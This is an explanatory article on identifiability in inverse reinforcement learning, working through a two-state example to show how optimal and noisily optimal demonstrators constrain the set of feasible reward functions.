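# Identifiability of reward functions from demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

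## Reward functions, demonstrations and what it means to identify a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, represented as a reward function, from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the inverse problem, the observed agent is called the demonstrator, and might be a human driver or a foraging animal.

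Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for an inferred reward: a machine can learn a skill from an expert's example, and a scientist can find out what a natural system is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

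Inferring a reward from demonstrations is hard mainly because many different rewards usually lead to the same behaviour. Someone who walks to work every day may enjoy walking or may dislike the bus, and watching the same walk for ten more years will not show which is true. Identifiability is the question of how far unlimited data can narrow down the reward.

Control theorists and economists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from an optimal policy to the criteria that lead to it, in some simple cases. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman asked for all of them, so non-uniqueness was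 part of the problem from the start. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and in the 1980s they developed dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who make a sequence of choices with later consequences, such as when to replace a machine. According to Rawat and Rust, Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 were among those who showed that choices alone do not determine the payoffs behind them. In machine learning the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later. The two literatures developed separately, the economists working mainly to forecast the effects of government policy and the computer scientists mainly to train agents, but they share much of their mathematics.

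### Decision processes, values and visits

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states s and a finite set of actions a. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

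The return of a run is its total discounted reward:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The value function of a policy is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

The action value is the expected return from taking action a now and following π from the next step on:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Several policies can be optimal, but they all share the same values, so V(s) and Q(s,a) without a superscript can denote the optimal values. In each state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q, and V(s) is that highest Q.

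The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action, from a given starting point:

d(s,a) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then a weighted sum over all state-action pairs, Σ d(s,a) r(s,a). The weights d(s,a) depend only on the policy and the environment, so the return is linear in the reward. Much of the theory of the inverse problem relies on this linearity.

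Some researchers let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this adds no generality in a fixed environment, because one can replace such a reward with its average over the possible next states. The choice matters only when the transition probabilities change.

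A small example has two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying in R earns a reward of 1, and every other state-action pair earns 0.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward r | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | L | 0 | 0.5 |
| L | move | R | 0 | 1 |
| R | stay | R | 1 | 2 |
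| R | move | L | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that stays in R for ever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(R) = 2. Moving from L to R earns nothing now and a value of 2 one step later, so V(L) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in L for one more step, or leaving R, is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the optimal policy is to move from L to R and stay there.

The occupancy measure gives the same value for V(L). Starting from L, the agent takes the action move once, with weight 1, and then stays in R with weights 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which sum to 1. The rewards for these two state-action pairs are 0 and 1, so the return is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

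### The inverse problem with perfect data

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the inverse problem as inferring a reward function from the policy an agent has computed from it. The article relates this problem to revealed preference, in which economists infer preferences from choices, but notes that work on preference elicitation typically deals with single decisions and inverse reinforcement learning with long sequences of them.

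In the idealised problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's whole policy, but not the reward. Real observers have a finite record of states and actions and must first estimate the policy from it. Cao and colleagues separate this statistical task from recovering the reward from the policy. They estimate π(a|s) as the fraction of visits to state s on which the demonstrator chose action a. The estimate converges to the true policy if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. This happens if every action has a positive probability in every state and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The observer can also estimate the transition probabilities by counting.

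Assuming that the observer knows the full policy is a stronger idealisation when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. In the two-state example, an optimal demonstrator starting in L moves once and then stays in R for ever. However long the recording, an observer of that single run sees L only once and never sees the result of leaving R. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes between knowing an optimal policy in full and knowing only the runs it produces, which reveal the policy only in the states it visits.

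The idealised problem also assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, because the observer uses those probabilities to explain the demonstrator's choices. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust consider it strong. They mention a study of professional tennis that instead takes the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game, and infers what servers believe about the effect of their serves.

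More data reduces estimation error but does not remove the ambiguity that remains even when the policy is fully known. Ng and Russell presented three algorithms, two that assumed a fully known policy and one that used a finite set of observed trajectories. In every case, a large set of rewards made the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

Where the ambiguity comes from is easy to locate. If the observer knew the optimal action values Q, there would be none, because the formula for Q can be turned round:

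r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

In the two-state example, moving in L has Q = 1 and leads to a state worth 2, so its reward must be 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the correct value. But an observer sees a policy, which depends only on how the Q-values of the actions in each state compare. The Q-value of moving in L is 0.5 higher than that of staying there, and even an observer who learned that gap exactly would not know whether the two values were 1 and 0.5 or 101 and 100.5.

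### Identified, partially identified, identified up to something

Skalse and colleagues formalize these ideas by treating a source of data as a function f from rewards to data, where f(r) is what an observer with unlimited data would see if the true reward were r. For a demonstrator, f(r) is the policy that the demonstrator follows under r. (If several policies are optimal, f needs a rule for ties. For their main result, they assume that the demonstrator gives every optimal action positive probability.) Two rewards r₁ and r₂ are in the same class if f(r₁) = f(r₂), and the division of all possible rewards into these classes is the invariance partition of f. The observer can learn which class contains the true reward, but nothing further from that source.

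The data identify the reward if every class has exactly one member. They identify it up to changes of kind X if two rewards are in the same class exactly when some change of kind X turns one into the other. They partially identify it if they rule out some rewards but leave more than one. The rewards that the data do not rule out form the feasible reward set.

Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest change that cannot be detected from demonstrations. If every reward in the two-state example increases by 3, every run collects an extra 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 whatever the agent does, so comparisons between policies stay the same. A demonstrator who cares only about these comparisons cannot reveal the general level of the reward in this environment, so without further assumptions the reward can at best be identified up to an added constant. Often the result is weaker. Adding a constant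 is a special case of potential shaping, which adds v(s) minus the discounted expected value of v at the next state, for any function v of the state.

Rawat and Rust frame the same question in terms of invertibility. The decision process maps rewards to a policy, and they ask whether a policy can be traced back to a single reward. Their version is broader because the demonstrator's discount factor and beliefs can also be unknown. Without restrictions, the reward cannot be uniquely identified in either version. Researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward remains. Skalse and colleagues prefer to describe the whole class of rewards that the given data and assumptions leave possible, so that practitioners can see how much they know about the reward before choosing one from the class.

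Whether an open class does any harm depends on what the reward is for. Let g(r) be the answer to some practical question when the reward is r. The ambiguity is harmless if f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), that is, if all the rewards that the data cannot separate give the same answer. In the two-state example, doubling the reward, so that staying in R earns 2, does not change how an optimal demonstrator behaves. Either reward therefore identifies the best policy in this environment. But suppose the demonstrator could start in R instead of L by giving up 1.5 units of reward once. Under the original reward, starting in R is worth 2 − 1 = 1 more than starting in L, so the demonstrator should refuse. Under the doubled reward it is worth 2 more, so the demonstrator should accept. The observed policy is the same under both rewards, so it cannot be used to determine which choice is right.

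Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examined are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. They can be inadequate for predicting behaviour in a changed environment. Such predictions are often the reason for wanting a reward, since an observer who only needs to copy the behaviour could copy the policy directly. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour is a poor guide to new behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Denmark, which had long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied little, so researchers could learn little from past changes about what a cut would do, and they had to recover car owners' preferences before they could predict its effect.

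### Three kinds of demonstrator

The function f depends on how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, which the observer has to assume. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest action value. A noisily optimal demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. The weight on the bonus is the temperature λ, and its inverse β = 1/λ measures the demonstrator's rationality. A near-optimal demonstrator may follow any policy whose suboptimality (the best achievable return minus the policy's return) is below some bound.

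The invariance partition as it stands does not cover near-optimal policies, because a single reward is then compatible with many policies and f is no longer a function. The feasible reward set is still well defined, and contains every reward under which the observed policy is suboptimal by at most the bound.

A second, simpler example shows how much the inferred reward depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator. A demonstrator chooses once between two options, after which the process ends, so transitions and discounting do not matter. Over many repetitions, the demonstrator picks the first option 80 per cent of the time. The reward has two unknown values, one for each option, but however many choices the observer records, the data amount to one number, 0.8. An optimal demonstrator would mix the options only if their rewards were equal. A noisily optimal demonstrator must value the first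 option more, by an amount that depends on the temperature. A near-optimal demonstrator could even slightly prefer the second option, as long as choosing the first 80 per cent of the time loses no more reward than the bound allows.

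## What a perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals

An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest action value, so comparing an action it takes with an alternative in the same state gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy. The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell described this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* before presenting algorithms that choose a reward from it.

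### Optimality as a list of inequalities

In the two-state example, let the letters a, b, c and d stand for the four unknown rewards: a for staying in L, b for moving out of L, c for staying in R and d for moving out of R. The observer sees the whole policy, which is to move from L to R and stay there. Staying in R for ever is worth c + 0.5c + 0.25c + … = 2c, and moving there from L is worth b + 0.5 × 2c = b + c. A policy is optimal if no one-step departure from it, in any state, improves the return. The two possible departures are to stay in L for one step and to leave R once, so there are two conditions:

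a + 0.5(b + c) ≤ b + c, which simplifies to a ≤ (b + c)/2

d + 0.5(b + c) ≤ 2c, which simplifies to d ≤ (3c − b)/2

The gap between the two sides is the action value of the demonstrated action minus that of the alternative. A reward belongs to the feasible set if neither gap is negative.

| Reward | a | b | c | d | Gap in L | Gap in R | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
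| Its negative | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | no |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Penalties only | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The data therefore rule out a demonstrator who dislikes staying in R and for whom every other reward is zero. But they cannot show whether the demonstrator enjoys staying in R, or gets nothing from it and only dislikes staying in L and leaving R.

Ng and Russell wrote the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Let R be the vector of state rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward in the current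 state is the same whatever the agent does next, so the demonstrated action is best if it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. This means P_πV ≥ P_aV, and substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality must hold in every state. The observer knows every term in it except R, so with n states and k actions the feasible set is the solution set of n(k − 1) linear inequalities.

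None of these inequalities has a constant term. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy them. The rewards that satisfy them therefore form a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward. This cone always includes the constant rewards. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, including the observed behaviour.

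Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because adding a constant to a reward on states, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. They treat this as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. The second arises because a single environment tests the demonstrator's preferences in only a few ways.

How many rewards the inequalities exclude depends on the policy and on the kind of reward the observer allows. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort problems with state-only rewards into three cases, in which no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, some do but only by letting it tie with alternatives, or some make it strictly better. The first case makes sense only if "non-zero" is replaced by "non-constant", because a non-zero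 constant reward makes every policy optimal. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example always moved. Under a state-only reward, moving out of L is optimal only if R is worth at least as much as L, and moving out of R is optimal only if L is worth at least as much as R. The two states must then have equal values, and therefore equal rewards. A reward on state-action pairs can explain the same behaviour without this restriction, because it can attach value to moving itself.

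### The feasible set as a cone at a corner

Occupancy measures give an equivalent description that also shows the shape of the set. Finding an optimal policy is a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The programme is to choose d(s,a) so as to

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to d(s,a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every s

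The equation is a balance of visits: the discounted visits to s are the starts in s plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to choose a number v(s) for each state so as to

minimise Σ μ(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this pair to describe the feasible set, which they later widen to allow for demonstrators who fall short of the optimum. The demonstrator's occupancy measure d_E is optimal under r exactly when some v satisfies the dual constraints and the two objectives are equal. The balance of visits turns the difference between the objectives into a single sum:

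Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a) = Σ d_E(s,a) [v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − r(s,a)]

The dual constraints make every bracket on the right at least zero. If the total is zero, each bracket must be zero wherever d_E(s,a) is positive, that is, for every action the demonstrator takes in a state it visits. Every feasible reward therefore has the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − p(s,a)

where the penalty p(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, state the same result for a policy known in every state, where v turns out to be the optimal value function and p the loss from taking a worse action. The part containing v is potential shaping of the zero reward.

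In the two-state example, the true reward corresponds to v(L) = 1, v(R) = 2 and penalties of 0.5 for staying in L and 1.5 for leaving R. The demonstrations require only that the two penalties not be negative, so the observer can otherwise choose both values and both penalties freely. These are four free numbers for four unknown rewards, so the demonstrations do not reduce the dimension of the problem.

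The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and its corners come from deterministic policies. For an agent that starts in L, the two-state example has three corners:

| Behaviour from L | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in L for ever | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2a |
| Move once, then stay in R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | b + c |
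| Move at every step | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (4b + 2d)/3 |

The polytope is the triangle with these points as its corners. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal if no point of the triangle has a higher return. Because the return is linear, it is enough to check the other two corners, which gives b + c ≥ 2a and b + c ≥ (4b + 2d)/3. These rearrange to the two conditions found above. Geometrically, a reward is a direction, and the best policy is the point of the polytope furthest in that direction. The feasible set contains every direction in which the demonstrator's point is furthest, and is called the normal cone at that point.

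A corner of the polytope has a wide normal cone, because a direction can tilt quite far before another corner becomes the furthest point. A point inside the polytope can be furthest in some direction only if all points are equally far, which means that all policies earn the same. If the demonstrator sometimes stayed and sometimes moved in both states, both conditions would become equations, a = (b + c)/2 and d = (3c − b)/2. Under any reward that satisfies them, every policy starting in L earns b + c. A demonstrator that mixed its actions only in L would be on an edge of the triangle, and only the first condition would become an equation.

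*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the cone is always built from the potential-shaping directions, plus one more direction for each constraint that holds with equality at the demonstrator's point. In an ordinary decision process, these constraints keep d(s,a) from falling below zero, so the extra directions come from actions the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator's point is in the interior, there are no extra directions.

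A demonstrator at an interior point determines the reward up to potential shaping, far more precisely than one at a corner, but that reward shows only that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies. Human recordings contain slips. If an observer assumes perfect optimality and treats a handful of slips in every state as optimal choices, the demonstrator's point moves from the corner into the interior, and the true reward is no longer in the feasible set.

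### If the policy shows every optimal action

Constant rewards are feasible because the inequalities allow ties. An observer can exclude them by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with some probability, as Skalse and colleagues do in their main result for optimal policies. Any action that never appears is then strictly worse than the ones that do, whereas a constant reward would make every action optimal and the demonstrator would have shown them all.

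They call the changes that remain undetectable optimality-preserving transformations. A reward r₂ is such a transformation of r₁ if some function v of the state satisfies

r₂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≤ v(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under r₁. The function v becomes the new optimal value function, and the equality condition keeps the optimal actions the same. Their theorem is that a policy showing all optimal actions determines the reward up to these transformations and no further. Compared with the feasible set, each penalty on an action never taken must now be greater than zero. In the two-state example, the conditions become a < (b + c)/2 and d < (3c − b)/2.

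The class is still much larger than potential shaping and rescaling would produce. Under the true reward, leaving R loses three times as much value as staying in L for a step, with gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. Under the penalties-only reward, the two mistakes lose the same amount. Both rewards lead to the same policy, but shaping doesn't change the gaps and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so neither can turn one reward into the other. An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best, but not how much better they are or, with three or more actions, how the rejected ones rank.

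Whether indifference can be identified depends on the assumption about ties. Amin and Singh let an indifferent agent behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore get some other agents wrong, so they don't require algorithms to recognise it. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem only because their indifferent agent has to randomise.

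### States the demonstrator never visits

An observer who sees runs instead of the full policy learns even less. Suppose the two-state demonstrator starts in R, stays there, and never visits L. The observer doesn't know what it would do in L. It might stay there for ever, for a value of 2a, or return to R, for a value of b + c. Staying in R must be at least as good as leaving in both cases:

d + a ≤ 2c and d ≤ (3c − b)/2

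With the true values c = 1 and d = 0, the reward for staying in L can be anything up to 2, and the reward for moving out of it anything up to 3. Neither has a lower limit, and both upper limits depend on d. For example, the reward for staying in L could be 100 per step if the reward for leaving R were −98 or lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that the runs of an optimal policy determine the reward up to a wider version of the optimality-preserving transformations, which must keep the set of optimal actions the same in visited states but can change it elsewhere. They point out that the reward in unvisited states is still partly constrained. If a transformation makes an unvisited state very attractive, it must also lower the reward for the transitions that lead there, or the demonstrator would have gone there. The runs of an optimal policy are among the most ambiguous of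 the data sources they compare, which include several kinds of preference judgement.

### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

An algorithm normally has to return one reward. If its designer does not state a rule for choosing, the details of the training process make the choice. Ng and Russell stated a rule. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrated action better than the next-best action by as large a margin as possible, summed over all states, and subtracted a penalty on the size of the reward. Written for rewards on state-action pairs, their programme is to

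maximise Σₛ (gap between the demonstrated action and the next best in s) − w Σ |r(s,a)|

over the feasible set, with no reward larger than a fixed bound in absolute value. A penalty on absolute values tends to push small rewards to exactly zero, so it favours sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. The bound is necessary because without it the margin could grow for ever. The weight w sets how much sparsity counts.

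In the two-state example, the two gaps add up to 2c − a − d. Suppose the bound is 1. If w is between 0 and 1, the solution is c = 1, a = d = −1 and b = 0. If w is between 1 and 2, the solution is c = 1 and zero elsewhere, which is the true reward. Above 2, the penalty outweighs any possible margin, and the solution is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a critical weight always exists and give a formula for it. They suggest searching for a weight just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward, which in this example is exactly the true reward.

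The rule recovers the correct reward here because the true reward happens to be sparse. A demonstrator with the penalties-only reward produces the same data, so the rule returns the same answer, which is wrong in that case. The rule assumes that the demonstrator's choices matter a great deal to it and that few things in the environment carry any reward. Both assumptions may be reasonable for a robot heading to one target, but the demonstrations can't confirm either of them. The scale of the answer is set entirely by the bound.

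Zhu and colleagues tested the programme on a 16 × 16 grid in which the agent could step in four directions or stay, with a 10 per cent chance of a random move at each step. They gave it the complete optimal policy, with w = 2 and a bound of 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and an unrelated reward scores about 0. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's action in 94 per cent of states, and the computation took 1.65 seconds. Since the constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal, the other 6 per cent are presumably states where actions tie or nearly tie. The similarity score is more informative than the match rate, but it comes from one map and one true reward, so it mainly shows that this reward resembles the kind the rule tends to select.

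They also warn that the programme is likely to return zero for a demonstrator that pursues one goal and then another, because no single non-trivial reward may explain all its actions. They propose cutting the recording where the goal changes and inferring a separate reward for each piece.

Komanduru and Honorio say that Ng and Russell chose the margin and the sparsity penalty to get a unique solution. They propose a different programme, which finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that give every comparison a margin of at least 1. Its advantage is a guarantee that holds when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. If some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 achieves a margin of β in every comparison, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. Where only ties are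 possible, β is zero and no finite sample is enough, because even the smallest estimation error can make the policy look suboptimal under every useful reward.

Even this rule can fail to select a single reward function. With state-only rewards in the two-state example, it requires the reward in R to exceed the reward in L by at least 1. Rewards of 1 in R and 0 in L satisfy this, as do 0 in R and −1 in L, and any pair between these two with a difference of exactly 1. The absolute values sum to 1 in every case.

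### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli call margin maximisation a heuristic, justified mainly when the aim is to imitate the demonstrator. They want to act well in a new environment, or under new restrictions, without knowing which feasible reward is the true one. They consider planning for the worst feasible reward potentially too cautious, and it is generally hard to compute. They instead choose the policy with the smallest average suboptimality over the feasible rewards.

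This problem is much easier because the return is linear in the reward. A policy's suboptimality is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return, and the best achievable return doesn't depend on which policy one chooses. By linearity, the policy's own return averaged over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The policy with the lowest average suboptimality is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward, which is the centroid of the set.

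An unbounded cone has no average, so one has to bound it, and the choice of bound is an assumption. The obvious choice, made in earlier Bayesian work, is to let every reward value range uniformly from −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others, even though it treats all reward values in that range equally. In the two-state example, if one draws the four rewards this way, staying put in both states is optimal about 14 per cent of the time, and each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal about 29 per cent of the time.

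They instead limit the optimal values and the gaps between actions, and adjust the limits so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume of rewards. The centroid averages the earlier expression for feasible rewards over this set. The shaping part averages to zero because v ranges symmetrically around zero. Each penalty on an action not taken ranges from zero to some limit C, so it averages C/2. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in each visited state. In a state that the demonstrator never visits, any of the k actions could be the best, and their algorithm gives each 1/k.

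To compute this, the observer needs a record of what the demonstrator did in each state, but not the transition probabilities. A demonstrator with a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so one visit per state is enough. Lazzati and Metelli show that the estimate is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ after ln(m/δ)/p runs, where m is the number of states the demonstrator visits and p is the probability that a run reaches the least accessible of them. Each run must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. For m = 20, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 60 runs.

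The method was tested on a 10 × 10 grid, where the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, the four arrow actions had the opposite effect, and in some trials the agent also had to avoid certain cells. The policy that was optimal for the centroid repeated the demonstrated actions as far as it could. It resembled a policy built to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure as closely as possible. However, the matching policy favoured the states where the demonstrator had spent most time, while the centroid policy treated all the states the demonstrator had visited alike.

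For comparison, they planned with an arbitrary reward meant to come from the feasible set, and the resulting behaviour had little in common with the demonstrator's. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, unless their appendix contains a misprint, the arbitrary reward was probably not feasible. The appendix gives the range of the random penalties as −0.5 to 0.5, and a negative penalty would make a rejected action better than the demonstrated one. The simulations also present policies as pictures, without scoring them against a true reward, so they show how the centroid leads an agent to behave but not whether the demonstrator would have wanted that behaviour.

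In the two-state example, the centroid is b = c = 1 and a = d = 0, which is the penalties-only reward plus 1. It gives both states a value of 2, so an agent using it would be indifferent between starting in L and starting in R, while under the true reward starting in R is worth 1 more. Suppose the two actions swap effects, much as the arrows did in the grid, but each state-action pair keeps its reward. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for choosing "move" in L, which now leaves the agent in L, so an agent that starts there repeats it forever and has a true return of 0. The best policy under the true reward chooses "stay" in both states, alternates between L and R, and earns 2/3 from the same start. Averaging is a sound response to having no further information, but it protects the agent only on average over the rewards that Lazzati and Metelli chose to count, so the agent can still do badly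 under the demonstrator's actual reward.

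## What a noisily optimal demonstrator reveals

A noisily optimal demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward. An observer who knows how the frequency of a mistake depends on the reward lost can therefore measure how much better one action is than another. This narrows the reward function down much further than a perfectly optimal demonstrator's behavior does, to a class with one free number for each state.

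### From a bonus for randomness to a policy

The bonus is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)), where H is the entropy of its choice of action in state s. With two actions, the entropy is 0 if the demonstrator always picks the same one, 0.50 if it splits its choices 80/20, and 0.69 if it splits them evenly. The temperature λ sets how much reward it will give up for randomness. The entropy bonus is a convenient way to model behaviour in which worse actions are rarer, though few people value randomness for its own sake. Economists derive the same behaviour without the bonus.

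Let V(s) now stand for the highest achievable value of this sum from state s, bonuses included, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) as before. In each state, the demonstrator has to choose probabilities m(a) that add up to 1 and

maximise Σₐ m(a) [Q(s,a) − λ log m(a)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the bracket must have the same value for every action. The whole expression is an average of the brackets, so their common value is V(s). This gives

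log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ

Since the probabilities add up to 1, it follows that V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) and

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

This is the softmax policy, which gives every action a positive probability. Raising λ makes the probabilities more uniform, and as λ approaches zero, the demonstrator's behavior approaches optimal.

### What the inferior actions show

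Comparing two actions in the same state removes V(s):

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = λ log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)]

In the two-option example no decisions follow the choice, so Q is the reward. A demonstrator who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time must value it λ log 4 more than the second, or 1.39 more if λ is 1. At 99 per cent, with the same λ, the difference would be 4.60.

In the two-state example, this separates the true reward from the penalties-only reward (−1 for staying in L and for leaving R), which a perfectly optimal demonstrator could not do. With λ = 1, the two rewards lead to different behaviour:

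| Reward | Moves when in L | Stays when in R |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 59% | 79% |
| Penalties only | 73% | 73% |

Under the true reward, the demonstrator makes the worse mistake, leaving R, about half as often as it stays in L, while under the penalties-only reward it makes both mistakes equally often.

Skalse and colleagues find a similar contrast in data where a person repeatedly judges which of two runs is better. If the person always prefers the run with the higher return, the answers reveal only the order of the returns. If the person sometimes errs, and errs more often when the returns are close, the frequency of errors also reveals the size of the difference, so noisy answers leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. The researchers caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

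With λ = 1 and two actions, a demonstrator takes an action whose Q-value is 10 lower about once in 22,000 choices. An observer of a thousand choices will probably never see it, and an estimated frequency of zero would imply an infinite difference in Q-values. Large differences are therefore the hardest to measure, and the estimate for a rarely chosen action depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the noise.

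### One reward for every value function

The differences in Q compare actions within a state. To recover the reward itself, the observer also needs V, because the reward is Q(s,a) minus the discounted expected V of the next state. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about V at all. Their Theorem 1 concerns a policy π that gives every action positive probability, in an environment with known transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its noisily optimal policy and v as its value function:

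r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

If the value function V equals v, rearranging the softmax formula gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s). For a given policy π, only one reward r solves this equation.

The other half of the proof is to check that an agent with this reward really has the value function v. Let V be the agent's actual value function and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the formula for V gives

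exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) g(s′))

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at least exp(γ g_min), where g_min is the smallest value of g. So in the state where g is smallest, g_min ≥ γ g_min. Because γ is less than 1, g_min cannot be negative. The same reasoning shows that the largest value of g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the softmax formula returns the policy π.

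Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints on the reward. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one value v(s) for each state. On a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, the reward has 500 numbers and the policy gives 400 constraints, so 100 degrees of freedom remain.

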